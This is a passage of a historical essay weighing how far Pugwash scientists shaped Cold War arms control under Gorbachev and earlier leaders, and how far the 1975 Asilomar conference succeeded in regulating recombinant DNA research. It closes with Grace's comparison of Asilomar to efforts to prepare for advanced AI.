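The argument that scientists helped bring about the ABM Treaty is weakest at the link between the Soviet scientists and the leadership. That link is well established for Gorbachev's change of policy, because Velikhov talked to Americans and then to Gorbachev. But Spencer (2025), in *How They Ended an Arms Race*, calls Velikhov extremely influential with every Soviet leader from Brezhnev onward. None of Gorbachev's predecessors changed policy as he did, so his willingness to listen must explain much of the change.

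### American seismographs in Kazakhstan

On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons for the rest of the year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. The Reagan administration declined, arguing among other things that nobody could verify such a halt.

According to von Hippel's account in Physics Today, Velikhov suggested to him at a conference in Copenhagen in October that if the American government didn't want to check whether the Soviets were testing, perhaps a private organisation would. Von Hippel found three interested Western groups, which sent delegations to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Only one, an American environmental organisation called the Natural Resources Defense Council, could go ahead. By July its seismologists were installing the first of three stations at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan,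 which finally put foreign seismographs on Soviet soil nearly a quarter of a century after the black boxes.

Gorbachev had Velikhov brief the Politburo, and many members disliked opening up without getting anything in return. Afterwards Gorbachev wondered aloud whether the project should go on. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" If the story is accurate, the scientists' speed mattered, because Gorbachev could no longer quietly refuse the Americans and would have had to throw them out.

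The stations made it harder to argue in Congress that a ban was impossible to verify. The House of Representatives called for a joint one-year halt if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections. The United States still did not join the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. In 1992 President Bush signed a funding bill that included a test moratorium, and American testing stopped that September. The Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime, so the seismographs can only be one of several causes of the American halt.

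This was not a Pugwash project either, although older members of the Federation of American Scientists had been meeting Soviet colleagues at Pugwash since 1957. Pugwash was more directly involved in nonoffensive defence, the idea of equipping an army so that it can hold its own ground but is not much use for an invasion. A Pugwash working group developed the idea, and one of its Soviet participants, Andrei Kokoshin, became a leading advocate of it in Moscow. In October 1987 von Hippel and three European proponents wrote to Gorbachev to recommend deep cuts in tanks, artillery and strike aircraft. He replied a month later that this was very much in line with his own thinking. In December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and cut 5,000 tanks.

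Gorbachev's polite answer to the letter doesn't show where his thinking had come from. Spencer, who was trying to document the influence of East-West dialogue on Soviet military policy, told Rotblat in 1994 that no Russian had ever given her proof that the idea came from the West.

### What Gorbachev told Rotblat

The most striking testimony in Pugwash's favour is Gorbachev's. According to Rubinson's review, he told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, especially Arbatov and Velikhov, had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Rotblat gave a slightly different account in the 1994 interview, saying that Gorbachev had sent a message to a Pugwash meeting crediting scientists with his new way of thinking, and that there was a record of it. These may be two separate occasions, but if they are the same one, it matters whether Gorbachev wrote "scientists" or "Pugwash scientists".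 In either case, a leader sending greetings to a conference is likely to be generous with credit.

Rotblat also believed that Pugwash had influenced Yuri Andropov, Gorbachev's patron, through senior Soviet participants. In the transcript he adds, "I haven't got definite evidence". The magazine version, Spencer's *The impact of Pugwash* (1996), omits this caveat and has him say that "we know" it from later discussions with people such as Arbatov.

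### The movement, the economy and American pressure

Wittner claims much more than Rotblat did. He calls Gorbachev a "movement convert" and traces the phrase "new thinking", Gorbachev's name for his foreign policy, to a 1946 statement by Einstein that the Russell-Einstein Manifesto later echoed. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* quotes Gorbachev saying in 1988 that the new thinking had "absorbed the conclusions and demands" of scientists, physicians, ecologists and antiwar organisations. Wittner holds that Gorbachev acted on activists' advice when he stopped testing, and again in 1987 when he stopped insisting that any deal on medium-range missiles in Europe must also restrict Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme. That second decision opened the way to the treaty that eliminated those missiles. Rubinson summarises Wittner as arguing that Gorbachev would probably not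 have been such a transformative leader without the movement.

Wittner also applies his argument to Reagan, who began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, a month after senators announced a resolution to freeze both arsenals. Polls found that about 72% of Americans supported a freeze. The timing matters because Reagan's language softened three years before Gorbachev came to power. This is weak evidence for Pugwash's influence, however, because Pugwash was never a protest movement. Ruth Adams, who helped run the first conference, told Spencer that Pugwash always tried to work through official negotiators. She contrasted it with the freeze campaign, whose impact in the United States she called enormous.

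Zubok gives more weight to Gorbachev's plans at home. Gorbachev wanted to reform the economy and raise living standards, and the effort to match every American weapon stood in the way. Before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, he warned his colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". The Chernobyl explosion that April had already shaken the leadership's faith in nuclear power of every kind. Zubok also credits Gorbachev's meetings with Western leaders, which persuaded Gorbachev that he could work with Reagan.

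Some people in the West credit Reagan's military build-up for Gorbachev's change of policy. The Nation's *Cold War to Star Wars* reports a more moderate version, in which the build-up sharpened the Soviet Union's sense of technical backwardness but mattered far less than decades of containment, and even less than the Soviet peoples' loss of faith in the system. One difficulty with the build-up theory is that Soviet designers estimated they could counter Star Wars, its most famous element, for about a tenth of what the Americans would spend.

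The record on Star Wars also complicates the case that scientists changed Gorbachev's policy. Von Hippel writes that Velikhov and Sagdeev advised Gorbachev on missile defence and that Gorbachev dismissed it as "sheer fantasy" in September 1985. But according to Zubok, the programme still worried him throughout 1986, and he let the Reykjavik summit collapse over it. By the time he separated Star Wars from other arms control issues in 1987, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged him to do so in a memo, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov was publicly arguing for the same thing. The US Congress had meanwhile limited Star Wars to research. The most ambitious disarmament plan of the period, the January 1986 proposal to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, came from a general staff chief and a deputy foreign minister.

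Economic strain explains why Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race, but not why he did it by halting tests unilaterally and letting Americans install seismographs beside his test site. There is a good case that scientists and activists influenced those choices. Zubok thinks reform was the stronger motive, but he names the Western freeze movement among scientists as one of two outside groups that helped move Gorbachev towards radical disarmament. The claim that they influenced the content and timing of Soviet policy is considerably easier to defend than Wittner's claim about what kind of leader Gorbachev would otherwise have been.

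### A strong claim on a small budget

Rubinson (2019) reviewed this scholarship for the funder in *Pugwash literature review*. He found that the organisation's complicated structure and lack of a central archive made its influence harder to assess, and that historians had paid little attention to its funding. Karnofsky concluded from the review that Pugwash had "a strong claim" to having moved international politics towards cooperation and disarmament. He also concluded that it was constantly short of money during this work and got most of its funding from philanthropists.

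The sums were small. In 1963, American Pugwash estimated that it needed $50,000. The next year it had an income of $21,000 and spent all but $500 of it. By October 1965 it faced a shortfall of about $9,000, and its finances improved only when the Ford Foundation began to give substantial help, at one point about $20,000 a year.

These figures understate what the conferences cost, because they cover only one national group. Cyrus Eaton, who hosted the first conference, also paid for all of the second. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) recounts that public money covered the third meeting, in Austria in 1958, but the organisers still had to raise $24,000 for the Americans' travel. That is more than American Pugwash's entire income for 1964. Eaton also lent his office staff, who processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers at a single conference. When Pugwash did without them at Baden in 1959,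 Rotblat thought the meeting less effective, probably for lack of proper organisation. The next year the American members broke with Eaton, whose public friendship with Khrushchev was damaging their reputations, and the money troubles got worse. Even several times the American budget would be tiny beside the cost of the weapons, so Karnofsky's case that Pugwash was a bargain depends much more on whether it had influence than on exactly what it cost.

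Karnofsky cautioned that the work was a literature review, not a detailed case study. He also doubted that donors could find a similar opportunity now, because it is hard to imagine leading scientists struggling to raise $500,000 a year for such a project. Coefficient Giving's current summary of the review omits both reservations and describes the meetings as having "likely contributed significantly" to cooperation and eventually to disarmament. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash in the 21st century, credit it with only a "modest impact on world politics".

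## The case that governments decided and used the scientists

Those who argue that Pugwash was influential all describe ideas passing from scientists to governments. Sceptics reply that influence also ran the other way. Governments chose many of the delegates, told some of them what to say, and questioned them when they came home. Lodovica Clavarino, a historian who contributed to the review forum by Evangelista and colleagues, notes that a regime could influence the network of scientists as well as be influenced by it.

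Scientists can appear to have originated a policy when they only presented it for their government. Suppose a government is already considering a treaty and sends a physicist to try out the idea at a conference. Foreign colleagues like it, and a few months later the government proposes it officially. To an outsider, the physicist seems to have changed the government's policy. The conference helped the government learn how others would react, but it didn't change anyone's mind within that government.

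The "black boxes" of 1962, sealed monitoring stations that Moscow took up soon after a Pugwash conference, could be an example of a government using the scientists. Moscow briefed its delegates, so it may have approved the idea beforehand and let the scientists propose it. The dates are also consistent with the idea having come from the scientists.

### China and Czechoslovakia

The best evidence of government control comes from Communist countries. The historian Gordon Barrett used newly available Chinese archives to study China's part in Pugwash from 1957 to 1964. In *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018), he shows that high-ranking Communist Party officials helped select the delegates, shaped their message and set their objectives. The delegates were supposed to win over sympathetic foreign scientists and demonstrate China's solidarity with the Soviet Union.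 In 1960 the party may also have hoped the delegates could open a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

Barrett found that political suitability counted for far more than scientific knowledge in the choice of China's delegates to Pugwash. He argues that attending the conferences helped China hide its nuclear ambitions and improve its image abroad. He thinks China's first atomic bomb test, in October 1964, made the deception impossible to keep up and was a major reason China withdrew from Pugwash.

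John Krige, reviewing the article in the same forum as Clavarino, called its hostility to China jarring. He pointed out that other participants had national strategies too, and that having nuclear weapons did not disqualify a country from taking part. Scientists from the three existing nuclear powers had dominated the committee that ran the conferences. Krige also complained that Barrett had no evidence China had fooled anyone. The other participants may have known that the Chinese delegates spoke for Beijing and that China was working on a bomb.

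If Krige is right, the bomb test is a weaker explanation for China's departure, because there was no cover for it to expose. The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union is an obvious alternative. Kraft and colleagues say that the two countries' worsening relations shaped China's participation, and Barrett (2022), in *‘Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism’*, dates the turning point in China's scientific outreach to 1960, four years before the test. But none of Krige's objections challenges the main finding that the party controlled its delegates. They broaden the sceptical case, because they imply that China was unusual mainly in how thoroughly it prepared its scientists.

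Czechoslovak scientists had to worry about both their own government and the Soviet one. Doubravka Olšáková describes their position in *Pugwash in Eastern Europe* (2018), an article on the limits of international cooperation under Soviet control. According to Krige's summary, the Soviet authorities controlled who went to meetings and judged whether the topics were suitable, partly through the Soviet Academy of Sciences and partly through the Moscow-backed World Peace Council. The Czechoslovak scientists still valued Pugwash as a rare chance to influence international policy through informal channels.

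In August 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak group begged Pugwash's leaders not to discuss the invasion at a meeting the following year, presumably because it feared the consequences for its members at home. The leaders refused, and Czechoslovak participation ended bitterly. The plea is evidence of Soviet power over the Czechoslovak group. But Pugwash's leaders insisted on discussing a subject that deeply embarrassed the Soviet government, which is evidence that the organization as a whole did not take orders from Moscow.

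### Western delegates

Rotblat liked to say that Pugwash scientists represented "nobody but ourselves". Krige thinks this was obviously untrue of many Westerners, and that historians have been too quick to contrast them with delegates from Communist countries.

One of his examples is the West German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. In April 1957 eighteen German scientists declared that they would not work on nuclear weapons, which infuriated the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. The West German Pugwash group eventually became established partly because Weizsäcker could calm Adenauer's fears, and Adenauer could rely on him to represent West German interests at the conferences. Another example is the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring, who represented his country at the International Atomic Energy Agency one day and attended a Pugwash meeting in his "personal" capacity the next.

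Krige's most interesting example is Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Krige argues that it made no difference whether Wiesner attended Pugwash meetings as a private person or as an official, because he would present the views circulating in the Washington establishment without being briefed. On this account, a government can get what it wants from a scientist without instructing him, as long as the right scientist is invited.

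Western governments could also influence who came by refusing visas. According to Sachse, Cyrus Eaton told reporters in September 1960 that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Eaton was a friend of Khrushchev and so not neutral, but a French scientist, Michel Magat, had a similar complaint in 1958. American officials had delayed his visa until it was too late to attend a radiation conference in Vermont. He suspected the reason was that they had refused him a visa in 1952 over his "pacifist activities", and he wondered whether Pugwash should meet in the United States at all.

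Evangelista agrees with Krige that Western delegates were not simply independent of their governments. He adds that some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House because it made foreign colleagues take them more seriously. These delegates used their ties to the government for their own purposes.

Krige's argument goes too far if it means that Western delegates said only what their governments thought. The State Department's ban on some advisers' talks with Soviet scientists would have been strange if it had trusted them to repeat the official line. Government scientists also disagreed about arms control, so Wiesner had no single official line to absorb. After a Pugwash conference in the spring of 1958, he told President Eisenhower and his science advisers that a test ban would not endanger national security. Other government scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller,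 regarded arms control agreements as appeasement.

### Technical advice and moral opposition

In his book *Redefining Science* (2016), Paul Rubinson makes the subtler argument that the American national security state drew scientists towards giving technical advice and away from opposing nuclear weapons on moral grounds. Officials treated science as a technical matter that served national security, and moral objections as emotional and therefore unscientific. Scientists who wanted officials to listen to them learned to leave those objections out.

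Rubinson's chapter in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes what happened to scientists who took different approaches. The chemist Linus Pauling, a signatory of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, picketed, petitioned and sued the government, and made clear that his objections were moral. Newspapers and members of Congress smeared him as a communist sympathiser. A group in St. Louis led by the biologist Barry Commoner told the public about the health risks of fallout but stayed strictly neutral politically to avoid similar attacks. The members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower created in 1957, had the most access. They urged arms control on two presidents, but always argued in unemotional, technical terms that it would make the United States more secure.

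Wiesner's 1958 report is a good example of the technical style. He told the committee that "no amount of Soviet testing would reduce the value of the American weapons". Pauling could not have made this argument for a test ban without giving up most of what he believed, but Eisenhower could accept it without doubting that the United States should keep its bombs.

Something similar happened within Pugwash. Kraft and Sachse report that in the early 1960s the Continuing Committee came to see Pauling, Bertrand Russell and the physicist Leo Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. The reasons differed, so this was not a purge of moralists. But Russell, who had written the manifesto and been the committee's first chairman, was withdrawing at about the time government advisers were starting to attend.

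The scientists may have preferred technical arguments anyway. Eugene Rabinowitch, who led the American group, believed that scientists could contribute because their training made them detached. Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences discussed a test ban, and inspection under a ban was also a technical problem. When Rotblat asked British scientists why they had ignored an earlier questionnaire about Pugwash, 17.5% of those who replied said they did not want to get involved in anything political. Government pressure probably pushed many scientists toward arguments they were already comfortable making, so it is hard to tell how much difference it made.

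### What Japanese members objected to

By the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates started their discussions from nuclear deterrence, the prevention of attack by the threat of retaliation, but many Japanese members did not. Akira Kurosaki's article on the Japanese members, in Kraft and colleagues' special issue, describes a group that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and had the support of most of the Japanese public. The Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa had signed the manifesto.

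Some of these members thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war came close to betraying the spirit of the manifesto. They had a point, because the manifesto had treated even renouncing nuclear weapons as only a first step, whereas deterrence requires both sides to keep their weapons ready. Japanese critics complained that accepting deterrence had turned the "balance of terror" into an "axiom of peace".

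The objection applies especially to the ABM Treaty, which many supporters consider Pugwash's greatest success. In arguing against missile defences, the American scientists introduced the theory of deterrence to the Soviet Union, which was still sceptical of it. From the Japanese point of view, this made things worse.

American and Soviet members could reply that governments were not offering abolition. Krige notes that many of these members saw deterrence as a necessary step towards eventual disarmament. He also criticises historians for assuming that only the dissenters acted morally, when scientists who built weapons were often just as anxious to prevent nuclear war. Whether the compromise was justified depends partly on whether the scientists could have achieved anything by refusing it, and that depends on how useful their access to governments was.

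### Whether influence required access

Defenders of Pugwash can accept most of the facts above and draw the opposite conclusion. If the aim is to change what a government does, the scientists who matter are the ones it listens to. Evangelista's point that Soviet scientists had easier access to power is one version of this argument. He calls their position the "paradox of state strength", because the system that gave them this access also left them less free to criticise their government. Kraft and colleagues likewise hold that Pugwash's influence depended on having governments' own scientists and advisers present, because its ideas had to reach governments somehow.

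Government advisers would be expected to attend the conferences under either view, so their attendance doesn't help decide between the two views. A better test is whether scientists had more influence when they were closer to a government, and whether that government then did anything it wasn't already inclined to do.

In the United States, the scientists' influence rose and fell with their access to the government. Rabinowitch visited Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, in March 1960 to promote the conferences, but Kistiakowsky was not at all sure they were valuable and told him so. A year later Wiesner had the job. He had attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. He wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a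 nuclear test-ban". After Lyndon Johnson became president, he cut the connections between Pugwash scientists and the government, partly because of accusations that Pugwash was a tool of Soviet propaganda. The scientists then increasingly struggled to influence American policy.

Rubinson calls the period around the 1963 test ban treaty the high point of the scientists' political influence in the United States. A sceptic would say that Kennedy already wanted a test ban and found Wiesner useful, whereas Johnson had no use for scientists like him. This is hard to rule out. If scientists have influence only when a president allows it, they are helping him do what he wants, though a president who wants a treaty may still need help to get one.

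The Soviet decision on missile defence is better evidence for the defenders. The Soviet government was deploying interceptors when the Americans began arguing against them, so the scientists were not simply repeating Moscow's view. The Soviet delegates' open dispute in 1967 also suggests that they still thought for themselves after being briefed, though it does not show how far their opinions moved the leadership. Most of this persuasion happened under Johnson, when the American group was out of favour in Washington. So the Americans did not need much influence at home to change minds in Moscow, although Ruina's and Kaysen's government experience may have helped.

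China is a problem for Pugwash's defenders, because its delegates were at least as close to their government as the Soviet ones, and China still built the bomb. Access to officials is useful only if they want to hear what a delegate has learned, and the Chinese Communist Party apparently sent its scientists abroad mainly to deliver a message.

Scientists could also lose influence by being close to government. The British Atomic Scientists Association, which Rotblat had helped found after the war, had vice presidents with ties to the establishment. When the British government decided to build its own bomb, these vice presidents in effect vetoed any antinuclear statement. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* says this left the association unable to influence policy, and it dissolved in 1959. Some people had influence without much access. Wiesner himself credited the 1963 treaty mostly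 to protest groups, which had no need to sound detached.

A case from the Vietnam War shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government is using scientists or being influenced by them. Christiansen and Simonen (2025) recount in *Dialogue Across Divides* that a small Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967 devised a formula to stop the war from escalating. Two French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and together with Henry Kissinger they could pass messages between Washington and Hanoi. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, later credited these contacts with laying the groundwork for the terms on which the two governments eventually began talks in Paris.

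Scientists started this initiative and the American government then used it as a channel, but the war continued for years. This happened under Johnson, while Pugwash strongly opposed the war, so a government could find the conferences useful even when it disliked what people said at them. McNamara's testimony is valuable because he was in a position to know, though he later became a frequent participant in Pugwash.

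### Recent claims

Christiansen and Simonen make their remark about Pugwash's "modest impact" in the first sentence of their book. Two pages later they write that its meetings helped lay the groundwork for seven arms control agreements, from the 1963 test ban to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Both statements can be true if the contribution to each agreement was small. Christiansen and Simonen have each worked with Pugwash for well over a decade, one in its international secretariat and the other on its council, so they have little reason to play down its achievements. But "modest impact" is a passing remark about the organisation's reputation, and the book doesn't try to measure Pugwash's effect on the Cold War. It covers the organisation's work since 2002, mostly in the Middle East and South Asia, and draws on 36 interviews, many of them with people who took part. Even for that period,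 they call the question of whether Pugwash had any impact on the countries involved "quite subjective".

One of their interviews suggests how a government might have regarded the meetings. Pervez Hoodbhoy, a Pakistani physicist, recalled that the chairman of his country's Atomic Energy Commission had asked him to attend, which he found very strange because he was an outsider to the nuclear programme. The chairman explained that Indians were going, so Pakistan needed someone there too, and reassured him that it was "pretty harmless". Pakistan's government, or at least this official, had a national purpose in sending a scientist to Pugwash, but the chairman apparently cared more about having a Pakistani in the room than about what that person would say.

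## The case that Asilomar worked

Supporters of Asilomar credit the scientists with four results: biologists everywhere observed the 1974 moratorium, the United States had safety rules about sixteen months after the conference, the public came to trust the scientists, and the research went ahead. This story is so popular that *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), which criticizes it, calls the meeting "near-mythic".

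Much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Paul Berg and David Baltimore organised the conference, and Donald Fredrickson ran the NIH when it turned the recommendations into rules. But letters, tapes and committee reports from the time confirm much of what they say.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student, joined Berg's laboratory at Stanford. The laboratory was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. SV40 had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, and nobody knew for certain whether it could cause cancer in people. Mertz planned to copy the virus's genes by putting them into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

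She described the plan the following June during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, was appalled. He feared that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might escape, colonise people and spread cancer, and he telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

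Berg was annoyed and argued back, but he also asked colleagues what they thought. Baltimore recalled that they considered the probability of harm small "but could not argue that it was zero". By autumn Berg had decided to postpone putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Other biologists were starting to worry too. When Berg lectured on his research in Sicily that summer, about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts.

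Mertz gave up more than Berg did. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how in 1972 she found a much easier way to join DNA and used it to combine SV40 with bacterial DNA. She could have tried to copy the result in bacteria, which might have made her the first person to clone a gene. Instead she destroyed the combined DNA in a steam steriliser, though no rule required her to. Her decision is some of the best evidence that the early concern was sincere, because she acted on it even though doing so hurt her career.

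In January 1973 Berg arranged a first, smaller conference at Asilomar, on tumour viruses. The participants found no evidence that any known laboratory virus had caused cancer in humans. Around the same time Berg had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all had been exposed. Nobody reported being ill, but the usual precautions had failed to prevent exposure.

In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and the combined plasmid worked in *E. coli*. The method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. Two young researchers urged the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the dangers before the conference ended. Participants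 voted overwhelmingly to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and by a smaller majority to publish it. *Science* printed the letter in September.

The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Berg remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. The group made that request three months later.

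### How well scientists observed the moratorium

The moratorium was narrower than its reputation suggests, and it lasted only about seven months. Berg's group asked scientists to put off making plasmids that would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and to put off joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The group asked only for careful thought before similar experiments with other animal DNA. It kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

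Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed" despite widespread consternation. The National Library of Medicine uses the same phrase. Grace also reports universal compliance, but her evidence is articles by Berg, one of them written with Singer. The three accounts are probably not independent.

The reactions of individual scientists are better evidence. A month after Berg's group announced the moratorium, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he promised to stop experiments he was already doing. Others complained, which at least shows they took the request seriously. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, wrote to *Nature* at once. A word missing from the journal's version of the group's letter had led him to think the group wanted to stop research he had been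 doing for years.

But the same community had not always kept its promises. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had been studying hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections. The NIH agreed to share such hybrids only with outside researchers who agreed in writing to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that some of them broke that agreement.

A laboratory that secretly broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing its results, since the paper would have revealed the violation. The field was also small. For both reasons, compliance was probably nearly complete, though it is hard to see how anyone could have known that every laboratory complied.

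### Matching precautions to risk

By February 1975 the main question was how to restart the research safely. The conference's answer was containment, which means keeping an organism away from people and the environment. Experiments that seemed more dangerous would need stricter containment, and a few would have to wait.

Physical containment depends on buildings, equipment and procedures. The NIH later defined four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory following good practice, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment uses organisms that can't survive outside the laboratory. Curtiss developed strains of *E. coli* with certain genes disabled, so that they needed a nutrient the researcher had to supply and would starve if they got into the sewers.

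The two methods are much stronger together. Suppose an experiment uses ten billion bacteria and the laboratory lets one in a million escape. If the 10,000 that escape are an ordinary strain, they might survive and multiply. If they are a disabled strain, and only one in a hundred million can live outside, then on average one bacterium would survive for every 10,000 such experiments. These figures are invented, and a real calculation would be only as reliable as its estimate of how disabled the strain is. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues later found that strains of this kind could survive, because ordinary *E. coli* in the same place burst open and released the missing nutrient.

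The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how the system worked. A biologist could take the insulin gene from human cells, but stray pieces of human DNA might come with it, and some scientists suspected that human DNA contained dormant tumour viruses. For this reason, one of the Asilomar working groups had put experiments with unsorted mammalian DNA in its highest hazard class. The NIH rules required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human gene, and few biologists had one.

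Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech, instead hired specialists to build an insulin gene chemically. Because they assembled the gene themselves, it couldn't contain an unknown virus, and the company avoided the strictest rules. It had bacteria producing insulin in 1978. One of the specialists, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". So the rules changed what biologists did, at least in this case.

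Discussion at the conference also changed what some participants recommended. The working group on animal viruses first proposed that most experiments could go ahead under existing National Cancer Institute rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. Lewis alone wrote a minority report, arguing that scientists should wait until they had safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the group issued an amended report that supported both physical and biological containment, which everyone signed. Between the two reports, the British biologist Sydney Brenner had led a session on biological containment, after which several scientists worked late into the night designing a safer virus for carrying DNA into bacteria. The meeting made biological containment central to the recommendations, although the idea was not completely new.

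On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened many of the participants by explaining what might happen to scientists and their universities if the research hurt someone. The organisers then stayed up writing a statement. They expected to lose a vote, so they hoped to present it as their own, but Brenner forced a vote the next morning. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had both signed the 1974 letter. The organisers had badly underestimated their support, unless Cohen was right that dissenters were afraid to speak. The organisers edited the statement again after the vote, which annoyed some people who had voted for it.

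### From the vote to binding rules

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The committee later modeled its own recommendations on a report by another working group, on plasmids. The NIH published its final guidelines in June 1976. Each text drew on the one before, so the scientists' influence on the content of the rules is the best documented of the four achievements.

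Turning general principles into detailed standards took a lot of work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson knew little about recombinant DNA when he became NIH director, and estimated that the controversy took a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978.

The NIH enforced the guidelines, which were not law, by threatening to withhold its grants. Companies were free to ignore them, but Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every committee recommendation. Berg thought companies were more careful than almost any university, because their neighbours would have picketed them and shut them down if they had been caught taking risks.

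Universities had at least one serious lapse. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently thinking it had been approved. Yi reports that the scientists kept working with the resulting bacteria after they learned of the mistake, before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The misconduct came out through a rumour and a reporter's phone call, which suggests that other violations could have gone unnoticed.

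### Research that continued

Scientists resumed most of the work, under restrictions that the NIH did not substantially relax until January 1979. Watson complained that "for a couple of years I just thought about regulations, not about science". But by 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them.

Officials began with strict rules and loosened them as they learned more, which Berg and Singer think is how regulation should work under uncertainty. In their view, governments too often wait until something has done obvious harm before regulating it, or keep strict rules after the risk has turned out to be minimal. They believe officials were willing to be flexible partly because the scientists had been open and prudent. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, take the first NIH guidelines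 as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

Supporters also say that Asilomar saved the research from a restrictive national law. Congress considered one in 1977 and 1978, as Fredrickson describes in two chapters of his memoir. It never passed such a law, but that doesn't show that the conference was the reason. Berg himself told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw that it could make money. Both explanations could be true, since the scientists' restraint may have gained them time until the commercial prospects became clear.

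### Public trust

In 2004 Berg wrote of the scientists' actions, "First and foremost, we gained the public's trust". He argued that the people who raised the alarm were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments, so the public had less reason to suspect a cover-up. He also thought it helped that many journalists attended the conference, because otherwise it would have looked like a secret meeting that imposed its conclusions on everyone else.

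Many people were not reassured. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that on the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting about banning recombinant DNA research, which would have affected Harvard and MIT. The council imposed a three-month ban, extended it to six months, and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Fredrickson called the agreement at Asilomar a commendable achievement but wrote that "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" followed it.

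Berg could reply that the public would have been even angrier if someone else had exposed the risks. That is plausible, but the scientists' announcement may also have caused some of the alarm. The conflict is much easier to document than the trust. An official at the National Science Foundation reported that Singer, discouraged by the aftermath, said she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years. In 1995 she and Berg wrote, more cautiously than Berg did later, that the debate had been contentious but that informing the public eventually helped to produce a consensus for the measured approach many scientists wanted.

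### What Grace found when she checked the story

Grace drew on the organisers' own accounts and on histories such as Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). She also interviewed Church, who had not been at the conference. She interviewed Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell about what makes efforts to prepare for AI look unpromising. MIRI warned that her conclusions had not been separately vetted.

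In MIRI's summary of the popular story, scientists saw a new technology's dangers in advance and stepped in. Grace found that they had less foresight than that. She was looking for action at least fifteen years ahead of a danger, because people preparing for advanced AI often hoped to act that early. The biologists were responding to experiments they could already do. Baltimore told her that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away, and that the new methods had taken him completely by surprise. Less than four years passed between Pollack's telephone call and the conference.

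In other respects the biologists' problem was more like the one facing people who worry about AI. The danger was fairly new and hard to estimate, and learning by trial and error might have been disastrous. But some of the most respected scientists in the field led the response, which Grace, writing in 2015, did not think was true of AI.

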